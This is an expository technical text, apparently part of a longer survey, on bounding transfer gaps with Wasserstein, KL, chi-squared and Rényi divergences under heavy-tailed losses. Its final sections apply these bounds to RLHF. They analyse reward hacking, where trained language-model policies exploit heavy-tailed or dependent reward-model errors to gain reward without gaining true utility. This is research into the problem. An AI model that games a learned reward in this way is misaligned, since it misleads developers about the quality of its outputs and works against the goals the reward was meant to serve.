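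In the far-point example, G_1 is about 0.01 and G_2 is about 100, so the order has to match the growth here too. The distance does not limit the slope of g, so it is insensitive to how far mass has moved. Two point masses at 0 and 0.01 have W_2 = 0.01, but G_2 = 1.0001, since g can be 0 at the first point and 1.0001 at the second, so house prices that differ by a cent are again far apart. In the top-tenth example, G_2 is about 4.67, while the true gap is 2.52, which the order-2 Wasserstein bound matches exactly.

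A small growth-class distance does imply a small Wasserstein distance of the same order. Leave the mass that P and Q share where it is, and move only the excess. Moving mass from z to z′ costs at most 2^(p−1)(|z|^p + |z′|^p) per unit, so

W_p(P, Q)^p ≤ 2^p · G_p(P, Q).

The point masses at 0 and 0.01 show that no such inequality holds in the other direction. For the same reason, G_p cannot be estimated by comparing a sample directly with a continuous distribution. However large the sample, g can be almost zero at every sample point and close to 1 + |z|^p nearly everywhere else.

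### Estimating a Wasserstein distance from samples

A sample does converge to its own distribution in Wasserstein distance, at a rate that depends on the dimension and the tails. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, consider n draws from a distribution P in d dimensions with a finite moment of order r > p. Writing P̂ for the empirical distribution, and leaving aside some boundary values of r, they prove that

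E[W_p(P̂, P)^p] ≤ C · (E|Z|^r)^(p/r) · (n^(−1/2) + n^(−(r−p)/r)) if p > d/2,

with n^(−p/d) in place of n^(−1/2) if p < d/2. At p = d/2 an extra logarithm appears. The constant C depends only on p, d and r.

Simple examples show that each term is necessary. If P puts half its mass on each of two points, the sample proportions differ from one half by about n^(−1/2), and that much mass has to move. If P is uniform on a cube, we can divide the cube into n small cubes of side about n^(−1/d). A sizeable share of these contain no sample point, so the mass there has to move a distance of order n^(−1/d).

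The tail term n^(−(r−p)/r) comes from power-law distributions. If the tail index is r, there is a fixed positive probability that no sample point lies beyond n^(1/r), even though P has mass of order 1/n beyond twice that distance. Moving this mass to the sample points adds about n^(p/r)/n to W_p^p, which is the tail term. When |Z|^p has infinite variance, its sample average has an error of the same order. For index 3 and p = 2 on the real line, W_2 shrinks only like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the data.

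More moments remove the tail term but leave the effect of dimension. If p < d/2, any r above dp/(d − p) is enough to make the tail term negligible. For p = 1 in 100 dimensions this is about 1.01, since the dimension already makes convergence so slow that only extremely heavy tails could slow it further. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, calculates explicit constants. For a distribution on a cube of side 1, with distances measured by the largest coordinate difference, his bounds on the expected order-1 distance give:

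| Dimension | Bound | Value at n = 1,000,000 | n for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 n^(−1/2) | 0.0024 | about 590 |
| 3 | 3.72 n^(−1/3) | 0.037 | about 51,000 |
| 9 | 1.82 n^(−1/9) | 0.39 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1.98 n^(−1/100) | 1.7 | about 10¹³⁰ |

The distance between any two distributions on this cube is at most 1, so in 100 dimensions there is no guarantee even with a million points. All moments are finite here, and the difficulty comes entirely from the dimension.

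A bound that assumes only power moments depends on a power of 1/δ, as in Chebyshev's inequality. To get logarithmic dependence, Chen and colleagues assume that E[exp(|Z|^a)] is finite for some a > p. This is far stronger than assuming a finite p-th moment, which is enough to make their worst case finite.

These rates matter for robust optimisation if the ball around the sample must contain the true distribution. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, point out that the ball's radius can then shrink no faster than n^(−1/d), and arbitrarily slowly if the tails are heavy enough. A KL ball centred at the sample never contains a continuous distribution, however large its radius.

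A guarantee about risk does not require the Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, obtain a rate of n^(−1/2) in any dimension, assuming only finite moments. A linear model's loss depends on the data only through the residual y − θ·x, so the worst case over a ball in many dimensions reduces to a worst case over a ball on the real line.

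Estimating the transfer gap through a Wasserstein distance between source and target requires estimating both distributions, including the target's labels. But the average loss on m labelled target points already estimates a fixed model's target risk with an error of order m^(−1/2) in any dimension, provided the loss has finite variance. The Wasserstein bound is more useful when the size of the shift is known in advance. For example, if a sensor's readings drift by at most 0.1, every W_p is at most 0.1.

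## Bounding the transfer gap by KL divergence

Unlike a Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence does not depend on how far the data move. A transfer bound based on KL therefore needs separate information about how large the losses can get, and the standard bound uses an exponential moment of the loss. Power moments of the source losses suffice only if a stricter divergence replaces KL.

### From KL divergence to target risk

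Fix a model f and write ℓ for its loss. For η > 0, let P_η be the source distribution reweighted in proportion to e^(ηℓ). Its density relative to P is e^(ηℓ)/Z_η, where Z_η = E_P[e^(ηℓ)] has to be finite. Putting this density into the definition of the KL divergence gives an identity that *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) applies to models that adapt to new data at test time:

KL(Q‖P_η) = KL(Q‖P) − η R_Q(f) + log Z_η.

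Since a KL divergence is never negative,

R_Q(f) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^(ηℓ)] ) / η.

This is a case of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. In the general form, KL(Q‖P) is the supremum of E_Q[g] − log E_P[e^g] over all bounded functions g. Here g is ηℓ, which may be unbounded as long as Z_η is finite.

The usual way to control Z_η is to assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the source, meaning that log E_P[exp(η(ℓ − R_P))] is at most η²σ²/2 for every real η. The inequality then becomes

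R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ KL(Q‖P)/η + ησ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(2·KL)/σ. Repeating the argument with −ℓ bounds the gap in the other direction, so

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ √( 2σ² · KL(Q‖P) ).

A loss between 0 and M is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, so the transfer gap is at most M√(KL/2). With a KL divergence of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1M. When the target is the top tenth of the source, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the bound is 1.07M, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed M.

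Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, show that the square-root inequality holds for every target under which the loss has a finite mean only if the loss is sub-Gaussian under the source with the same σ. They also cite a related result on transport by Bobkov and Götze, which states that the Wasserstein distance W_1(P, Q) is at most √(2σ²·KL(Q‖P)) for every Q exactly when every loss with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ.

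The inequality with a free η does not require a sub-Gaussian loss. It requires only that the loss have a finite exponential moment under the source at the chosen η. In the earlier example, the loss is z², the source is normal with variance 1, and the target is normal with variance 2, both with mean 0. This loss is not sub-Gaussian, but E_P[exp(ηz²)] = (1 − 2η)^(−1/2) is finite for η below 1/2. At η = 1/4, the reweighted source P_η is exactly the target. The KL divergence is 0.153 and log Z_η is 0.347, so the bound is (0.153 + 0.347)/0.25 = 2, which equals the target risk. The KL bound can therefore be finite when the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is infinite, provided that the loss has a light enough tail.

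### When training chooses the model

The derivation so far is for a fixed model. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, extend it to a model W that a possibly randomised algorithm has chosen using the sample. They measure how much W depends on a training point Z_i by their mutual information I(W; Z_i). This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of W and Z_i and the distribution that the pair would have if the two were independent. With n source points and no target data, their theorem gives

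|E[R_Q(W) − R̂_P(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2σ² ( I(W; Z_i) + KL(P‖Q) ) ).

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to two distributions of the pair (W, Z). In the first, Z is the training point Z_i, which comes from the source and has influenced W. In the second, Z is an independent draw from the target. The KL divergence between them equals I(W; Z_i) + KL(P‖Q). For a good algorithm, the mutual information tends to zero as n grows, but KL(P‖Q) does not shrink.

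When the training set also contains target points, these add only their mutual information to the bound. Wu and colleagues suggest increasing the weight on the target data's average loss towards 1 as the sample grows.

This bound places its conditions on different distributions from the fixed-model bound. It reverses the KL divergence to KL(P‖Q), with the source P in the numerator and the target Q in the denominator, and it requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian when W has its usual distribution and the data point is drawn independently from the target. The reversed divergence can be finite even if the target puts mass where the source has none, but source data cannot confirm the assumption about losses under the target.

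The theorem's general form has a separate condition for each direction of error. The upper bound on target risk minus training error requires only the expectation of exp(−λℓ) under the target, which is finite for any non-negative loss. Wu and colleagues use this condition in an example with normal data and squared loss. They wrongly call the loss sub-Gaussian, but their inequality for its exponential moment holds for negative exponents, the ones the upper bound uses.

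In that example, the source and target distributions are normal with variance 1 and means that differ by Δ, and the model is the average of the source sample. For large n, the true gap is Δ² and the bound is √(2Δ² + 4Δ⁴). At Δ = 3 these are 9 and 18.5, but at Δ = 0.1 they are 0.01 and 0.14. The square root makes the bound loosest, relative to the true gap, when the shift is small. Wu and colleagues remove the square root under an additional condition on the learning problem.

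For a fixed model and a non-negative loss, the same one-sided argument works with a power moment. The inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, which gave one-sided bounds for plain averages, leads to

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ √( 2 E_Q[ℓ²] · KL(P‖Q) ).

No exponential moment appears, but the second moment is the target's. If it is infinite or unknown, the bound gives no number.

An exact formula is available for one class of algorithms. Bu, Aminian and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Generalization Error of Transfer Learning with Gibbs Algorithm*, study learners that draw a model at random, with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−γ · training loss). The training loss gives weight α to the target data and 1 − α to the source data. The expected difference between the target risk and the training error on the target data then equals

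I_SKL(W; target data | source data) / (γα),

where I_SKL adds the KL divergences in both directions between the joint distribution and the independent one. The theorem assumes only a non-negative loss and independent source and target samples. It has no source–target divergence because it compares two quantities that both concern the target. In Bu and colleagues' example of estimating a mean, the difference does not depend on how far apart the source and target means are. A distant source can still produce a poor model, with high target risk and high training error on the target data.

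### A small KL divergence and a large change in risk

The exponential moment in the Donsker–Varadhan bound is a real restriction. Let the loss be the data value itself, with a Pareto source of index 3 and minimum 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. The probability of a loss above 10,000 is 10⁻¹². Now let the target raise this probability to 10⁻³ and keep the shape of the distribution on each side of 10,000. The density ratio is 10⁹ above the threshold and about 0.999 below it, so

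KL(Q‖P) = 0.001 · log(10⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02.

Losses above 10,000 average 15,000, so they contribute 0.001 × 15,000 = 15 to the target risk, which rises from 1.5 to about 16.5. The sub-Gaussian formula with the source variance as σ² would limit the rise to 0.17.

Moving the threshold further out makes the KL divergence even smaller without reducing the damage. If the target exceeds a threshold T with probability 10/T, its risk is always about 15 higher than the source's:

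| Threshold T | Target probability of exceeding T | KL(Q‖P) | Rise in risk | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.020 | 15 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 | 15 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000038 | 15 | 10¹⁰ |

In the second row, a sample of 10,000 target points has only a 10% chance of containing a loss above the threshold.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible for every source distribution with a finite mean and a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. They were studying language models trained on a learned reward with a KL penalty, but the theorem is about distributions in general. Raising the probability of exceeding T to c/T adds at least about c to the mean, and its cost in KL divergence is at most about

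(c/T) · log( 1 / Pr_P(ℓ > T) ).

For the Pareto source, the logarithm is 3 log T, so the KL divergence tends to zero. For a source with tail probability exp(−√T), which has finite power moments of every order, the logarithm is √T and the divergence still tends to zero. The logarithm grows at least as fast as T only when the tail is exponential or lighter, and the divergence then stays near c or above it, however large T is.

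The mean can even grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero as T increases. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student's t source with 3 degrees of freedom. They raise the probability of exceeding T to T^(−0.8) instead of a multiple of 1/T. For the Pareto source, the same change adds about 1.5 · T^0.2 to the mean.

A finite exponential moment is therefore necessary for any guarantee that depends on the target only through KL(Q‖P). Agrawal and Horel prove that a non-negative loss has finite risk under every target at finite KL divergence from the source if and only if it has a finite exponential moment under the source. The same condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the target risk converges to the source risk as KL(Q‖P) tends to zero. Without it, the risk can still be finite under individual targets.

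Mutual information has the same weakness, because it is also a KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues show this in an example with no distribution shift. They draw n independent values with tail probability exp(−t^θ), where θ < 1, then select the largest with probability c/log n and otherwise select one at random. As n grows, the mutual information between the selection and the data stays bounded, but the expected selected value grows at least like (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

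For example, take θ = 1/2 and c = 1, so that a typical value has mean 2. With a million values, the mutual information is 0.74 and the selected value has mean 17. With a trillion, the mutual information is 0.84 and the mean is 31. If the values are errors in the estimated quality of n models, a selector that rarely looks for the most extreme error can still be badly biased.

### Divergences that match weaker moments

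A bound on the chi-squared divergence excludes these targets. Since w has mean 1 under the source,

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E_P[ (w − 1)(ℓ − R_P(f)) ],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ √( χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(ℓ) ).

Agrawal and Horel note that statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. It requires only that the loss have finite variance under the source. The chi-squared divergence squares the density ratio, so a ratio of 10⁹ contributes heavily even on an event of probability 10⁻¹². In the table, the chi-squared divergence grows with the threshold while the KL divergence shrinks.

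The bound holds in the example but is loose. With a chi-squared divergence of 10⁶ and a variance of 0.75, it limits the rise to 866, while the true rise is 15. Equality would require w − 1 to be proportional to ℓ − R_P, so the density ratio w would have to increase linearly with the loss. In the example, w jumps at a single threshold.

The one-sided bound with the reversed KL divergence does much better on the same pair. KL(P‖Q) is about 0.001 and the target's second moment is about 300,000, which gives a limit of 24.5. This limit doesn't change as the threshold T increases, because the second moment grows in proportion to T and KL(P‖Q) shrinks like 1/T. But anyone who knew the target's second moment would already know about the large losses that the source sample is too small to reveal.

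Hölder's inequality covers moments other than the second. For any p > 1,

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ (E_P|w − 1|^(p/(p−1)))^((p−1)/p) · (E_P|ℓ − R_P(f)|^p)^(1/p).

As in the earlier Hölder bound on the target risk, the fewer finite moments the loss has, the more the density ratio must have. For example, if the loss has finite moments only up to order 1.5, the ratio must have a finite third moment.

Higher moments of the loss can also tighten the bound. The earlier, uncentred version gives these limits on the target risk of 16.5 in the first row of the previous table:

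| Order p for the loss | Order p/(p − 1) for the ratio | Factor from the ratio | Factor from the loss | Bound on target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 100,000 | 1.6 | 159,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 1,730 |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 63 | 2.0 | 129 |
| 2.9 | 1.53 | 14 | 3.2 | 45 |

The source has no finite moment of order 3, so the loss factor tends to infinity as p approaches 3. The best choice of p is close to 2.9. Chi-squared is the most familiar repair, but it is far from the best one for this pair.

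The equivalence of Agrawal and Horel has a version for each of these divergences. Suppose that a guarantee has to give a finite risk for every target at finite divergence from the source. For non-negative losses, the exact condition under the source is then:

| Divergence | Exact condition on the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 distance | bounded, apart from events of probability zero |
| KL divergence | finite exponential moment |
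| Chi-squared divergence | finite second moment |
| Divergence based on the r-th power of the density ratio, r > 1 | finite moment of order r/(r − 1) |

Each divergence, from the L1 distance down to chi-squared, excludes more targets than the one before, which allows heavier-tailed losses. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) derives inequalities that each bound an expectation under one distribution by a divergence and moments under the other.

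PAC-Bayes bounds involve the same trade, with distributions over models in place of distributions over data. The prior π plays the part of the source, the trained distribution ρ that of the target, and a model's generalisation gap that of the loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average gap under ρ by √(1 + χ²(ρ‖π)) times the root mean square gap under π. If every loss has variance at most v, the mean square gap has expectation at most v/n. Markov's inequality then gives a theorem that appears in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021). With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

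E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂] + √( v (1 + χ²(ρ‖π)) / (nδ) ).

### Infinite variance and stretched-exponential tails

Two papers from 2026 replace mutual information in ways that suit heavy-tailed losses. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, use Hölder's inequality. Suppose the losses have a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, so their variance may be infinite. (The paper calls this order q.) Let r = p/(p − 1), let h(w|S) be the density with which the algorithm outputs model w after seeing sample S, and let h(w) be its average over samples. The paper measures dependence by

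V_r = E_W[ ( E_S |h(W|S)/h(W) − 1|^r )^(1/r) ],

where W and S are independent draws from their own distributions. The generalisation gap of a fixed model has mean zero over samples, so the expected gap of the trained model is an average of this gap times h(w|S)/h(w) − 1. Hölder's inequality separates the two factors. The inequality of von Bahr and Esseen then controls the p-th moment of the sample average, with the result

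|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ 2^(1/p) · C_p · V_r · n^(−(p−1)/p).

Here C_p is the largest value of (E|ℓ − R|^p)^(1/p) among the models. The rate in n is the same as for a plain average for a single model, provided V_r stays bounded as n grows.

The dependence measure V_r can be large. If the sample determines which of k models an algorithm picks, and each is equally likely to be picked, V_r is about k^(1/p). With 1,000 models and p = 1.5, it is about 100, so it takes a million training points for the factor n^(−1/3) to cancel it. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues show that V_2 is small for Gibbs algorithms at a fixed temperature, but they assume bounded losses for this result, and losses with infinite variance require r above 2. Their theorem also covers only one distribution, so a transfer guarantee would need a separate bound on the gap between source and target.

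Zhang and colleagues modify the logarithm instead. For losses with stretched-exponential tails of parameter θ, they use what they call a shifted-log divergence:

D_θ(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ( log(w + A) )^(1/θ) ],

where A is a constant of at least 1 that depends on θ. With θ = 1 and no shift A, this would be the KL divergence. Their decorrelation lemma, which takes the place of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, bounds the target risk of a non-negative loss by

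R_Q(f) ≤ 2^(1/θ) · D_θ(Q‖P) + E_P[ exp(ℓ^θ) ].

If the last expectation is infinite, dividing the loss by a suitable constant makes it finite for any loss in this family.

The lemma follows from bounding wℓ at each point. If ℓ is at most (2 log(w + A))^(1/θ), then wℓ is at most 2^(1/θ) · w · (log(w + A))^(1/θ), whose source expectation is the first term. If ℓ is larger, then w is below exp(ℓ^θ/2), so wℓ is less than ℓ · exp(ℓ^θ/2). This is at most exp(ℓ^θ) when ℓ is large enough, which a large constant A guarantees in the second case.

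The KL divergence can be small even when the mean rises substantially, and the exponent 1/θ in the shifted-log divergence corrects this. For example, a source with tail exp(−√t) has θ = 1/2. Raising the probability of exceeding 10,000 from e^(−100) to 0.001 raises the mean by about 10. The logarithm of the density ratio above the threshold is 93, so the KL divergence is only 0.09. The shifted-log divergence squares this logarithm because 1/θ = 2, which gives a contribution of 0.001 × 93² ≈ 8.7, close to the rise in the mean. With a threshold of a million and a probability of 10⁻⁵, the mean still rises by about 10 and the contribution is 9.8, but the KL divergence is only 0.01.

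When source and target are equal, the shifted-log divergence is (log(1 + A))^(1/θ) rather than zero, and the exponential moment in the lemma adds a further constant. The bound can therefore rule out an enormous transfer gap but cannot establish that a small shift has a small effect. Zhang and colleagues also bound D_θ by (D_α + C)^(1/θ), where D_α is the Rényi divergence of any order α above 1 and C depends on α, θ and A. This expresses the result in terms of a standard divergence but makes it considerably looser. In the first example D_2 is about 86, so this bound on D_θ is above 7,000.

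The lemma does not extend to power-law losses. For a Pareto loss, E_P[exp(ℓ^θ)] is infinite for every θ > 0, even if the loss is divided by a constant, because exp(ℓ^θ) eventually exceeds every power of ℓ. Bounds based on source moments then have to use Hölder's inequality, which requires the density ratio to have enough finite moments.

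## Training on a learned reward with a KL penalty

In the transfer problems so far, the target distribution was fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models, the training process produces the target distribution. Developers start from a base language model, ask people to compare pairs of its responses, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model that scores responses. Then they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses.

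The source P is now the distribution of the base model's responses, and the target Q is the distribution of the policy's. The reward model learned from P but has to be accurate on Q, and training moves Q towards high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. To keep Q where the scores are reliable, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

E_Q[U] − β · KL(Q‖P),

where U is the reward and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

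### The implied guarantee

Let V be the true utility of a response and X = U − V the reward model's error. The change in utility is the change in reward minus the change in error:

E_Q[V] − E_P[V] = (E_Q[U] − E_P[U]) − (E_Q[X] − E_P[X]).

The last bracket is a transfer gap, with the error in place of the loss. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base model, the KL bound from the previous section gives

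E_Q[V] − E_P[V] ≥ (E_Q[U] − E_P[U]) − √(2σ² · KL(Q‖P)).

For example, with σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5, a reward gain of 1.5 guarantees a utility gain of at least 0.5. So if the error has a light enough tail, a large enough reward gain near the base model implies a utility gain.

### Heavy-tailed error

If the source distribution has no finite exponential moment, another distribution can have a very large mean at a very small KL divergence from it. Kwa and colleagues extend this result from distributions of rewards to language models. They choose a reward threshold T, then multiply the probabilities of all strings with rewards above T by one factor and those of all strings with rewards below T by another. Strings on the same side of T keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions over strings equals the KL divergence between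 their reward distributions. A language model can reproduce any distribution over strings by giving each next token the right conditional probability, so the reweighted distribution is a possible policy.

If utility has a finite exponential moment, a small KL divergence also keeps mean utility close to its value under the base model. The reward can then grow without limit while utility is no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

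Suppose utility is standard normal and the error follows the Pareto distribution from the previous section's table. A policy that raises the probability of an error above T to 10/T again gains about 15 in reward, but its small KL divergence limits any gain in utility to 0.2 at T = 10⁴ and 0.003 at T = 10⁸. If utility is independent of the error, this policy does not change utility.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a density ratio proportional to exp(U/β), so it exists only if E_P[exp(U/β)] is finite. When the upper tail of the reward is heavy, this expectation is infinite for every β, so the penalised reward has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

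### Light-tailed, independent error

Training on the learned reward works much better when error and utility are independent and their tails are light enough. Since exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), the optimal policy reweights utility and error separately, and for a given β, average utility rises as much as it would without any error. If both are normal, the average of each rises by its own variance divided by β. With both variances equal to 1 and a KL divergence of 10, the reward rises by 6.3 and utility by 3.2. With an error variance of 9, the reward rises by 14.1 at the same divergence, but utility rises by only 1.4.

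Kwa and colleagues state that if error X and utility V are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, expected utility tends to infinity as β tends to zero. (The formal statement omits independence, but their discussion assumes it.) A single finite exponential moment is not enough for this result. Suppose X is exponential with mean 1, V is standard normal, and the learned reward is U = X + V. For β ≤ 1 there is no optimal policy, because E_P[exp(U/β)] is infinite. For β > 1 the optimal policy raises expected utility by 1/β, which stays below 1 however large the KL divergence becomes. The theorem holds if E[exp(cX)] and E[exp(cV)] are finite for every c > 0.

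The same boundary appears if one drops the KL penalty and simply keeps the base model's responses with a reward above a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues prove two results about this procedure, both for independent error and utility:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (with a mild regularity condition) and the tail of utility is lighter by more than a factor of t, average utility among the selected responses returns to the base average as t grows.
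- If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility among the selected responses grows without limit.

The first proof splits the possible values of utility into four ranges. In the range around zero, the tail of the error is so flat that selection hardly changes the distribution of utility. The other three ranges contribute little because they require either an extreme utility or two fairly large values at once, and a single enormous error is much more likely. For standard normal utility and three kinds of error, average utility among the selected responses is:

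| Reward threshold | Normal error, variance 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Pareto error, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

When the error has a Pareto distribution, moderate selection is useful but extreme selection achieves almost nothing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

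### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models available in 2024, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight.

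The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the generated text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. One outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution, but the data were also consistent with a light-tailed one. The generated text is the more relevant test because RLHF doesn't start from a model that emits random tokens. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the bad policies exploit such events.

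The guarantee also depends on the tail of the error, not of the reward. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed reward as a strong sign of a light-tailed error, because otherwise heavy tails in error and utility would have to cancel out. They consider such cancellation unusual, but it could happen if a few responses are catastrophic. A reward model with a limited range would score a catastrophic response much like a bad one, so the error would be as heavy-tailed as the harm even though the reward was light-tailed.

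In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as often close to light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring token strings, but those they found were too improbable under the base model to exploit at a low KL divergence. Using a newer reward model, Zhang and colleagues trained a KL-penalised policy to find such strings, which produced a heavy upper tail of rewards and eventually lower scores from a second reward model. However, this result concerns rewards under a trained policy, while the theorems' condition applies to the base model.

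### Finite strings, dependence and training

A model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many strings, so its rewards are bounded and every exponential moment is finite. The rewards can still be large, however. In the Pareto example, capping errors at a million would reduce the reward gain of 15 at T = 10⁴ by less than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

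Independence is harder to defend, because reward models may well make their largest errors on particular kinds of response. Assuming instead that the error averages zero at every level of utility is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest rewards then come almost entirely from the noisy region, so selecting for them cannot raise average utility above 1. (The paper says average utility tends to 0 as the reward threshold rises, but the limit is 1, because responses near the top of the noisy region need a smaller error to pass the threshold.) Moving the noisy region to utilities between −2 and −1 would make the limit −1, below the base average of 0, so selection can be harmful even when the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

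The open reward models tested by Kwa and colleagues look light-tailed, yet earlier work at OpenAI found that utility began to fall as optimisation of a learned reward continued. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and utility explains this fall. The form of the dependence also matters when the error is heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimising the measure then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

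The theorems also show only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. A run that samples a million responses will almost certainly miss an event with a base probability of 10⁻¹², so training would have to reach such responses gradually, through more common ones. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which might also raise utility.

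They see a greater danger when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. Their toy model has three settings: the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of responses that exploit the reward model, and how extreme those responses are. More extreme exploits increase the KL divergence, which the policy can offset by exploiting less often or by lowering quality. Once the reward is large, lowering quality loses much less reward than exploiting less often. Another risky objective is a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL penalty. When that function is close to its maximum, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL divergence, which brings utility back towards the base average.

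### Clipping and pessimism

Clipping the reward at some level B is the simplest way to restore the moment condition. It makes every exponential moment of the upper tail finite, so an optimal policy exists for every β. But as the penalty weakens, that policy approaches the base model restricted to responses whose original reward was at least B. The table of thresholds therefore applies to clipping too. With Pareto error, a cap of 3 yields a utility gain of about 1.3 at a KL divergence of 2.3, while a cap of 100 yields a gain of 0.03 at a divergence of 13.8. Both clipped rewards meet the moment condition, but the one with the higher cap still favours the largest errors.

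A low cap also does harm when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are clipped, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping does less harm when the reward was never the intended goal. For instance, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

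Clipping caps accurate high scores as well as inflated ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it.

### A Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues keep the reward and replace the KL divergence by a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, which penalises large density ratios more heavily. If the constraint D_α(Q‖P) ≤ ε is binding, the optimal density ratio is proportional to

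(U − t)₊^(1/(α−1)),

where the threshold t depends on ε, and the subscript means that responses with rewards below t get probability zero. For α = 2, a response 100 above the threshold gets ten times the weight of a response 10 above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the ratio would be e⁹⁰. As in Hölder's inequality, the reward needs a finite moment of order α/(α − 1).

Their guarantee covers rewards with stretched-exponential tails. If θ is the tail parameter and K the scale of the centred reward under the base model, every policy satisfies

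E_Q[U] − E_P[U] ≤ K · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α(Q‖P) + C)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C depends only on α and θ. This follows from their two shifted-log inequalities in the previous section. The result rules out an unlimited reward at a fixed divergence, but it does not say whether utility improves. To obtain a bound on utility, one can apply the same inequality to the error X and subtract the result from the reward gain.

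The constants make such a bound very weak. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the proof requires C to be at least about 9.1, so the bound permits a rise of 335K even at zero divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is zero at zero divergence, and at D₂ = 1 it limits the rise to 1.3 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They show that its Rényi divergence from the base model is at most

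(1/(α − 1)) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ),

which never exceeds log n. For n = 16 and α = 2 this is 2.1. By their lemma on the maximum of n draws, the expected reward cannot become arbitrarily large for fixed n.

The corresponding result for utility is less favourable. When utility is standard normal and the error is independent and Pareto with index 3, the highest-reward response out of a million typically has a reward of around 100, but its average utility is only about 0.04 above the base model's. Choosing from far fewer responses gives a higher average utility.

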